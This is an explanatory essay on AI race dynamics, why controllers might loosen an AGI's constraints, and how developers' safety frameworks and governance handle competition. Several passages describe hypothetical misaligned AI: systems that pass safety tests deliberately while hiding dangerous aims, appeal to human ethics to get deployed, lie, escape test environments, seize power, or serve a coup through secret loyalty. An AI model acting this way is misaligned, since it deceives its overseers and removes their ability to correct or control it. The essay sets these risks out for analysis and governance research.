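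If every company has to spend 25% on safety, capability research rises to 75% at the expense of customers, and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common limit on capability research, the risk would be 4%. Gan also finds that making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies did not speed up. Because they do, it falls only to 66%. This loses about a quarter of the benefit, but the research is still worth doing.

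These figures depend on a scenario that Gan took largely from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 75% risk and the 50% spent on capability research are assumptions, and Gan adjusts the strength of competition to match them. If the starting risk were 25%, a common limit would lower it to about 4%. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their size.

A safety measure can also make a product more competitive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow for this with the formulas

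$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad S = A X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

where $p$ is performance, $S$ is the odds of avoiding disaster, and $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the computing power spent on each. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly spending pays off, and $\theta$ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If customers buy only safe systems, as they might with self-driving cars, $\theta$ can be zero or negative, and there is little or no conflict between safety and success.

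When $\theta$ is high, a developer becomes more dangerous as it grows. If $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, doubling the computing power it uses for each purpose lowers its odds of avoiding disaster by 16% when $\theta=1.5$, but raises them by 19% when $\theta=0.5$. Jensen and colleagues find that when identical developers compete, cheaper computing power makes them less safe exactly when $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$.

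Even a good estimate of how much a safety measure would reduce an AI's usefulness isn't enough to predict whether a company will adopt it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that lost usefulness is an important predictor of a measure's political feasibility, but may account for less than half of that feasibility. Modeling developers as weighing safety against usefulness works well for some decisions and poorly for others.

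### When careless methods spread

The models so far assume that each developer calculates its best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) instead assumes that developers copy whatever seems to be working for others. This is the approach of evolutionary game theory, which biologists first used to study how behaviours spread in animal populations. In the paper's model, developers race through several steps towards dominating some area of AI. Safe developers pay an extra cost and advance one step at a time. Unsafe ones move faster but may suffer a disaster and lose what they gained.

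A simplified version shows when safety spreads. Each developer's payoff is the final prize divided by the time it takes to win, ignoring the extra cost of being safe. Unsafe developers move $v$ times as fast as safe ones but have a probability $q$ of disaster. Two safe developers get $\tfrac12$ each, and two unsafe ones get $\tfrac12 v(1-q)$ each. When a safe developer competes with an unsafe one, the safe one gets nothing and the unsafe one gets $v(1-q)$.

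Everyone is better off being safe if $v(1-q)<1$. But for safety to spread from an even mix of the two kinds, safe developers must do better on average in that mix, which requires $3v(1-q)<1$. With $v=1.5$, the results are as follows:

| Chance of disaster | Better for developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe methods | Unsafe methods |
| 33% to 78% | Safe methods | Unsafe methods |
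| Above 78% | Safe methods | Safe methods |

Regulation helps in the middle range, where all developers would gain from being safe but copying one another leads them to cut safety. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a review of this work, concludes that the other two ranges need no regulation. When the risk is low, punishing every fast developer reduces useful innovation. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), penalties avoid this harm if they apply only where developers have voluntarily committed to safety.

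The advice against regulating low risks fits ordinary products better than it fits AGI, because in these models the disaster mostly hurts the developer that caused it. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) describes the risk as falling more on individual developers or users than on everybody. If the disaster would also kill outsiders, a 10% risk that developers are collectively willing to take could be far too high for society.

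In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They put participants into 172 pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback. The probability was the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

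The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the groups facing maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Players' appetite for risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice. In the fullest statistical analysis, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%.

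The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. Being ahead made players more careful after both had chosen safely, but the effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed. People playing for small sums may also behave differently from a company's board. Still, the result about copying an opponent matters for AI companies, because it suggests that one careless release could make others less careful even if the technology has not changed.

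### Can rivals hold back together?

Armstrong's race happens once, and nobody can pause or respond to what a rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can do both because each can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

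A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate $\beta$ as its rival's does. (These are different from the exponents that Jensen and colleagues use.) Let $\lambda$ measure the danger per unit of time if both firms race. The outcome depends on two thresholds:

- If $\lambda<(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the danger is too low to hold the firms back, and Fudenberg and Koh find that lasting restraint is impossible in their main type of equilibrium.
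- If $\lambda$ is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and restraint are stable.
- If $\lambda>(1-g)\alpha$, restraint is stable, and racing all the time is not.

With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At $\lambda=0.9$, each of two firms will race if it expects the other to race and hold back if it expects the other to hold back. In one example with these values, a leader that temporarily slows down against a rival that always races earns only 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, but even this small loss makes slowing down a mistake.

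Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can develop a model for a long time before its rival sees it, it can build a large lead before the rival responds. In the middle range, restraint may therefore last only if the delay is short. This is compatible with Armstrong's result that information is dangerous, which concerns a single race, where a team can learn that its rival is close. When firms keep responding to each other, information also lets them notice when a rival abandons restraint.

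In Gan's baseline, the risk of catastrophe also rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that when the same resources are split between more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. They may do so because staying out would not protect them from a disaster caused by a rival.

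Gan calculates how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world before a racing company accepted it:

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is how much arriving a month earlier improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With $N=3$, $r=0.25\%$, $\kappa=0.075$ and $\pi=0.5$, the month must cut the total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. If the companies decided together, 0.25 points would be enough, because they would count the whole danger and none would gain an advantage from speed. The period would then last 69 months instead of 18.

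If one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three accepted the same limit.

Many people describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by building AGI whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither built it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes this. Suppose that winning is worth $W$, losing to a rival costs the same amount, and a disaster costs $D$. If $p$ is the chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster, building AGI while the rival pauses is worse than both pausing when

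$$p>\frac{W}{W+D}$$

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The following table shows what a developer can expect with $W=1$, $D=9$ and $p=20\%$:

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 0 | −2.6 |
| Developer builds | −1.0 | −1.8 |

The developer should pause if the rival pauses and build if the rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a rabbit if they expect the others to leave. At $p=5\%$, building alone would be worth 0.5 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

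Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield set out five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Each corresponds to something in this example:

- **High trust** means that a developer is confident the others will cooperate. Here it should pause if it thinks the chance of this is above 44%.
- **Shared upside** means that cooperating together is valuable. It would raise the 0 in the table.
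- **Low exposure** means that a developer loses little if it cooperates alone. Changing the −2.6 to −2.0, perhaps because the winner would share some benefits, lowers the confidence it needs from 44% to 17%.
- **Low advantage** means that there is little to gain from cheating a developer that cooperates, which is the −1.0 in the table.
- **Shared downside** means that it is bad for everyone if nobody cooperates, which is the −1.8.

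Some of these conditions depend on beliefs that may be wrong. Askell and colleagues think it would help to correct the belief that safety risks can be ignored, as well as exaggerated views of how much developers' interests conflict. They also warn against focusing only on who is ahead, since a developer can gain from cooperation even when its rival gains more.

Armstrong's model can't represent this kind of cooperation because it has no option to pause. Teams in the model care about disaster, but at an enmity of $e=1$ they consider a rival's safe success just as bad. A company whose leaders would much rather lose to a competitor than die has an enmity well below 1. Lower enmity makes the race safer in the model, and could also make it possible to stop.

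### Is there really a race?

Critics object to calling AI development a race partly because they think the description is inaccurate. A race has a single finish line, but customers can switch to a later, better model. In Gan's baseline, which allows for such switching, a company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the main commercial prize only 55% of the time. A competitor may also be further behind than people think, as happened in the missile race.

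The other objection is that such talk could create the race it describes. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, cited by Fernández Domingos and Han, argued in 2018 that the rhetoric of a race may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing takes time and money away from alignment research, makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety, and encourages secrecy. If Fudenberg and Koh are right about secrecy, it would make racing harder to stop. In their middle range, a race can be self-fulfilling, because the same firms may race or hold back depending on what they expect.

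The main reply is that the incentives are real whatever people call them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence seems extremely unstable, because a country that falls months behind might stay behind permanently. Hunter Ash, another critic of a pause, argues that AGI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act, so a country that loses the race may have no chance to strike back as it could after a nuclear attack. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

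In the formula above, the threshold is 50% only when $D=W$, so that figure is too high if a disaster would be much worse than winning would be good. The essay on the prisoner's dilemma also points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. But how bad losing would be does affect how much trust a developer needs before pausing, so Ash's worry about a secret project remains. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

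Whether race talk is self-fulfilling therefore depends largely on how dangerous the people in charge think AGI is. If they think the risk is very low, they will race even if nobody mentions a race. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it isn't zero, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said it is probably not negligible. At 10%, a mutual pause is stable only if each leader thinks a disaster would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. One commenter on the essay doubts that every leader would think so, because building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age.

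Experts also disagree about how hard it would be to reduce competitive pressure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts. One expects the pressures seen in the car and chemical industries to be stronger in AI because the winner may take everything. Another thinks developers could avoid acute catastrophes with "a little bit of coordination", for example by jointly owning an insurer and using it to police each other.

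## Why might the people who control an AGI loosen its constraints?

An AGI that escaped control could kill everyone, including its controllers, so even selfish controllers have a reason to confine it, monitor it and limit its powers. In the race models, competition can outweigh that reason. But people might also loosen the constraints when no rival is close behind, and some of them would be neither reckless nor malicious.

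Sotala's 2018 book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* discusses five reasons why someone might release a confined AGI: profit or competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, ethical or philosophical conviction, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation. Any one of these is enough, and a person with the right authority could let an AGI out even if it could never break out by itself.

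### Profit and competition

Human supervision slows an AI system down. Suppose an agent needs one minute for each step of a job and then waits nine minutes for a person to approve the next one. It completes 6 steps an hour, while a competitor's agent that needs no approval completes 60. Sotala expects companies to respond by giving their systems more authority a little at a time, so there may never be a single moment when anyone decides to release an AGI.

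Armed forces face similar pressure. Sotala cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who gives three reasons for governments to reduce human control over weapons. Remotely piloted drones depend on communication links that an enemy can jam. Air combat may require decisions faster than humans can make them. And routine drone flights are so dull that boredom contributes to accidents, while operators are expensive to train and pay. Some missile defences already leave a person only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

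Sotala's main business example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 because its staff had installed new trading software incorrectly. The loss nearly destroyed the firm. Other firms went on trading automatically, because a firm that waits for a person to approve each trade can't compete for opportunities that last a fraction of a second. The case is good evidence that companies will trust fast systems with enormous sums. It is weaker evidence that they would knowingly risk their own destruction, because Knight's managers never knowingly accepted a loss of that size.

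Sotala also argues that established firms will be slower to hand over control because they have more to lose, while startups will gamble to overtake them. Suppose a gamble has a 20% chance of earning $1 billion and an 80% chance of causing $5 billion in damage. A startup worth $10 million can lose no more than that, so its expected gain is $192 million. An established firm that would have to pay for all the damage expects to lose $3.8 billion.

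This argument fits the companies that use powerful models better than the companies that build them. Knight was one of the largest traders of American shares, but being established did not protect it. The leading AI developers are also large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. A developer like this has a great deal to lose, but it may sell access to thousands of startups with much less to lose, each of which decides how closely to supervise the agents it runs.

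Consumers also reward autonomy, as two products from 2026 show, although neither is an AGI. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI launched them in September for people on more expensive plans, then opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

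An assistant that asks permission before sending every email saves its owner little time, so the seller has a reason to make it ask less often. But sign-up numbers don't show how much authority people give their agents, or whether they withdraw it after an expensive mistake.

### Crime and moral conviction

A criminal might want an AGI to act independently because that could protect them from punishment. Sotala reports the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's argument that if someone gives an autonomous agent a general goal, such as maximizing profit, and the agent then decides to commit a crime, prosecutors may be able to charge its creator with recklessness at most. Another legal scholar, Shawn Bayern, describes how an American could set up a limited liability company, put an AI system in charge of it through the operating agreement and then withdraw, leaving no human in control.

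The same separation could appeal to terrorists. They could set up an AI-run organisation to plan an attack on a shopping centre and risk only the money it spends, rather than risking their lives by attacking in person. Most terrorist groups would not want to destroy the world, but Sotala mentions religious groups that think its destruction is necessary for salvation and extreme environmentalists who think the planet would be better off without people.

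Such groups are unlikely to control a leading AGI unless they steal one or someone publishes one. Ordinary criminals also need a functioning society to spend their money in. Legislators could close the gap in current law that LoPucki describes by holding people responsible for what their agents do. Criminal aims are therefore a larger worry for systems that many people can copy than for a system inside a well-guarded company.

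Other people might release an AGI because they think confining it is wrong. Sotala suggests that a designer could come to see an AGI as something like a child that deserves its freedom, and cites the philosopher David Gunkel, who has raised the question of moral rights for machines. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly argued that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and that Google should ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Google put him on leave and later dismissed him. Lemoine had no authority over the system, but a founder with the same conviction might.

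People can act on moral concern for an AI system without releasing it. In 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare, without giving them any wider freedom. But an AI system could also exploit sincere concern. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a system trying to get itself deployed would have a reason to appeal to people's ethics whether or not it deserved their sympathy. He expects the ethical concerns to be legitimate in at least some cases, which would make such appeals harder to dismiss.

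### Confidence that the system is safe

If a careful team releases a dangerous AGI, it will most likely be by mistake. The team might underestimate what the system can do, or wrongly believe that it shares human values.

Carlsmith begins with reasons to doubt that anyone would deploy a dangerous system. If developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, he expects to see companies struggling to sell the robots, rather than robots killing people's cats all over the world. Systems that obviously misbehave aren't useful enough to deploy, so the ones to worry about are those that do excellent work in every test but would still seek power in some situation the tests didn't cover.

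Passing a test is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system could pass it on purpose. Suppose the controllers think there is a 20% chance that their AGI has dangerous aims, and suppose a safe system would always pass their tests. If a dangerous system would pass only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of dangerous aims to 7%. If a dangerous system understands what the testers are looking for and would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to 19%. Controllers who assumed the 30% pass rate when the real rate was 95% would underestimate the risk by more than half.

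A system's usefulness is easy to see. Carlsmith imagines that scientists create chimpanzees more intelligent than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they design vaccines and clean energy technology in return for food and entertainment. When a pandemic begins, people face very strong pressure to use the chimpanzees more widely. Anyone who refuses their help may lose an election or a war to someone who accepts it. The chimpanzees may cooperate at first, then find opportunities to take power as people use them in more places.

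### Why the most optimistic controller acts first

When several groups can each release an AGI, the most optimistic group in effect decides whether one is released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this happens even if every group wants only what is best for the world. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but only one had to think it was a good idea, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

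In their model, an action has a true value $V$, and each of $N$ actors estimates it with an independent random error. An actor goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. When $V$ is negative, the probability that at least one actor goes ahead is

$$P = 1 - F(-V)^N$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is smaller than $x$. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then makes the mistake 16% of the time:

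| Actors who could release the system | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

None of these actors is biased towards optimism. The estimates are correct on average, but the highest estimate decides what happens.

Actors who understand the problem can correct for it without talking to each other. Each should ask what the action is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues find that two actors should each act only if their estimate is at least 0.54, and four only if it is at least 1. With four actors and a true value of −1, that rule cuts the chance of a mistaken release from 50% to about 9%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect all actors, since those who allow for their own fallibility avoid it.

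AI companies would find this correction hard to apply. A company that waits may lose the market to one that doesn't, so its controllers are weighing more than what is good for the world. They may also misjudge their rivals. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building one and told colleagues, and this helped to start the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

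Treating developers' errors as independent is also a simplification. If all developers rely on the same safety tests, their mistakes will tend to coincide, so adding another developer makes less difference than the table suggests. But a fault in those tests could then mislead them all at once.

Requiring a group to agree before anyone acts works much better than relying on individual restraint. If any one of seven people with the same 16% error rate can release a system, at least one will release it by mistake 70% of the time. If four of the seven have to agree, they will make that mistake only 1.5% of the time, again assuming independent errors. This rule can protect against one overconfident executive, but it can't stop another company from going ahead.

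### Taking the risk knowingly

Someone who expects to die anyway has much less to lose from a dangerous AGI. Sotala attributes this argument to the economist James Miller, whose examples are a person dying of natural causes and a leader losing a war. If they care mainly about their own survival, even a small chance that the AGI will save them is better than almost certain death.

Consider a person who cares only about surviving. Let $q$ be their chance of survival without the AGI, $h$ the chance that the AGI would save them if they would otherwise die, and $d$ the chance that it causes a disaster that kills everyone. Releasing it improves their chances when

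$$(1-d)\,\bigl(q + (1-q)\,h\bigr) > q$$

With $h = 50\%$, a healthy person with a 99% chance of surviving should accept at most a 0.5% risk of disaster. Someone with a 50% chance should accept up to 33%, and someone with a 2% chance up to 96%. So these three people can make different choices even if they agree about how dangerous the AGI is.

Few people are completely selfish, and most dying people have children or friends they want to outlive them. A dying executive may also need the consent of healthy colleagues to loosen an AGI's constraints. A defeated government is more worrying, because its leaders may all face death or prison and may already control the AGI. Delay also harms desperate people more, since a patient with a month to live can't wait for a safer AGI the way somebody with decades left can.

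People in no such danger may also deploy a system they suspect is dangerous. According to Carlsmith, they might expect to profit from it before it misbehaves, or think that any misbehaviour would be rare, small or easy to correct. They might also want power, prestige, the thrill of discovery, a way to cure diseases, or to stop someone else from deploying first. He notes that people have often risked their lives for glory, their country or a scientific discovery, so an AGI's controllers might take the chance even if it could kill them.

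Self-preservation is especially poor at preventing a danger that builds up over many decisions. If 1,000 deployments each carry an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 63%, but each decision-maker sees only the 0.1%. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where each emitter adds very little to the harm. Someone who would never have accepted all 1,000 deployments together may still think one more is worth the risk.

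### When people stop checking advice

A confined AGI can gain control without escaping if people always do what it recommends. This matters for designs such as the Scientist AI, which depend on people making the decisions. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala describes an AGI that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

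Each employee can reasonably fear rejecting the system's advice. Suppose a manager loses 1 unit for following bad advice, because everyone blames the system, but loses 10 for rejecting good advice. A manager who is 60% sure the advice is wrong expects to lose 0.6 by following it and 4 by rejecting it. Following the advice is safer for the manager unless they are more than 91% sure it is wrong. People can therefore carry out recommendations that they privately think are mistaken.

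Sotala gives examples from systems much simpler than an AGI. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil documented statistical models that judges used in sentencing and school officials used to dismiss teachers. Some people doubted the results and could point to likely errors, but they still deferred to the models unless they could prove them wrong. Soldiers who trust a robot to find enemy snipers may also shoot wherever it points, in which case giving the robot its own gun would change little.

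Checking also seems less worthwhile as a system improves. A reviewer can justify the work if one recommendation in ten is bad, but may go years without finding a mistake if only one in 10,000 is. A manager who wants to cut costs then has a reason to end the reviews, even though one of the rare bad recommendations could give the system more power.

A company can resist this by reviewing a random sample of recommendations, planting deliberate errors to see whether reviewers notice them, and protecting people who object. These measures work when people can recognise a bad recommendation after careful study. If the AGI understands the company's business far better than its employees do, they may have no independent way to judge its advice, and even a conscientious reviewer may end up approving everything.

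### Using an obedient AGI to seize power

An AGI that does exactly what its controller wants can still be catastrophic for everyone else. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that AGI could give the groups that control it overwhelming military, economic or political power. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

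Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. If each participant independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 59% for a plot that needs five people and about 0.003% for one that needs 100. Replacing most of these people with obedient AI systems would remove one of the main protections against a coup.

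Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make this possible:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or military leader replaces human personnel with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project builds systems that appear to serve their users but secretly serve the project's head. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup.
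- **Exclusive access.** A few senior people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons development until they are strong enough to take over.

Controllers who want to seize power have a direct motive to remove safeguards. An AGI that refuses illegal orders, keeps records that outsiders can read or needs approval from several people would be useless for a coup. Such a controller may object to a safeguard because it works, even if it costs nothing and improves the product for ordinary customers.

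A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that using AI to stage a coup would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems, and they couldn't easily have other people supervise those systems while keeping the plot secret. This should alarm a cautious plotter, but anyone who attempts a coup this way is likely to be unusually confident that the AI is loyal, for the same reason that the most optimistic of several developers is the first to release an AGI.

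The argument depends on one group having access to far better AI than everyone else. A coup is harder if rival companies, courts and several parts of a government all have comparable systems, because the plotters face capable opponents. But sharing access widely also increases the number of people who could release a dangerous system by mistake.

### Who controls the leading companies in 2026?

After Anthropic goes public, its founders would have considerable freedom to decide how careful to be. Their special share gives them a narrow majority on almost all shareholder decisions but no right to profits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the arrangement was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. According to Lichtenberg, each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and 846.8 million shares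 are about 5% of the company, so each founder owns roughly 1.4% and the seven together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away four fifths of that.

Investors can't outvote the founders, which makes it easier for the founders to pay for safety when investors want faster releases, but also lets them overrule investors who want more caution. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the special share, its vote follows that of the public shareholders, so one founder can't control it alone. The share disappears if the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. These rules apply to shareholder votes, not to everyday decisions about which safeguards a model should have.

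The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, is a separate check. In October 2026 it had one empty seat and four trustees: the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule it if they act together.

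The trust's majority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board three weeks before the filing. The trust chose the directors for four of the seven seats, but one of those seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and chief executive Dario Amodei could break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't fully judge how secure its powers are.

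Under OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which is a public benefit corporation. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop a release. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation was not a fully independent check on the company.

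OpenAI's history also shows that formal authority over a company may not be enough to control it. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Such a conflict is unlikely at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the board.

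None of these structures protects a company from competition. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Founders who are protected from their shareholders may still loosen an AGI's constraints because they fear losing to another company.

### The case for expecting caution

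Dangerous products can be extremely expensive for their makers. Carlsmith cites the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He also notes that drug companies compete hard to be first without a general collapse in safety, possibly because customers, regulators and courts punish unsafe drugs. An AGI developer would have similar reasons to avoid a visible accident, especially if the developer had billions in cash that victims could claim.

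Employees can also restrain a company, since researchers with rare skills can refuse to work on a system, warn the public or move to a competitor. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted in November 2026 that their strongest internal models were safe to release. But employees who own shares also gain from fast growth, and OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to restore an executive the board had removed. If AI systems take over employees' work, employees will have less power to restrain the company because it will no longer need their cooperation.

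Self-preservation is probably the strongest reason for caution when the danger is immediate and obvious. Nobody who made a virus that could kill everyone would want it to leave the laboratory. But an AGI may be extremely useful, appear safe and cause no harm for years. The people who control it then have to judge whether its aims put them in danger, and if they very much want the benefits, they may be too ready to believe that it is safe.

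Small accidents could make controllers more cautious before a large one happens. If weaker systems lie, break out of test environments or take resources without permission, companies will have evidence that their methods don't work. Carlsmith thinks this would help but warns against relying on it. Training a system not to lie may only teach it to avoid lies people can detect. More capable systems should also be better at predicting what people will catch, so accidents could become rarer even if the systems were no safer. Controllers who saw fewer accidents would have a reason to relax their safeguards as the systems became more dangerous.

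## What have AI developers done when safety was costly?

In the spring of 2023, experts inside and outside the leading companies largely agreed on what a careful AI developer should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, and 51 replied. About 98% agreed at least somewhat that a company should assess a model's risks before release, test it for dangerous abilities, have outsiders audit it, restrict unsafe uses and have people try to break its safeguards (red teaming). Across all 50 statements, only 4.5% of ratings expressed disagreement.

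Experts who worked at the companies agreed most with these practices, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. The researchers chose people who knew the subject, so a sales manager or an investor might have answered differently, and the anonymous answers didn't commit anyone to act on them. But if a company later skipped one of the practices, it was probably not because experts thought it a bad idea.

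Every statement had a positive average, but agreement was weaker on some practices that affect a company's position against its rivals. Average agreement was 0.4 for notifying other labs, 0.6 for avoiding sudden jumps in capability, and 0.7 for letting labs scrutinise one another. About 16% disagreed with avoiding jumps, the highest share for any statement. Competition can't explain the whole pattern, because notifying a government before deployment was also among the five least popular practices.

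### What a company may do if its rivals are less careful

In their frontier safety frameworks, companies say which safeguards they will apply. The three best-known frameworks have all made some allowance for competition. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

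By 2025 the exception was wider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still described as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower those safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate.

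OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. Google DeepMind had made a similar reservation in February 2025, when it presented its measures as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

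Anthropic revised its policy again in February 2026, and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the revision its most significant yet. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is that if one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it gave up the older commitment before any rival had tested it.

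OpenAI starts from its full safeguards and may lower them when a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic starts from its own plan and has adopted extra commitments that apply when it can be confident that the other relevant developers meet the same standard. A promise like Anthropic's could help companies hold back together, since each would know that its own restraint might lead others to do the same. However, a company that finds it hard to verify what its rivals are doing may never be confident enough to act on such a promise.

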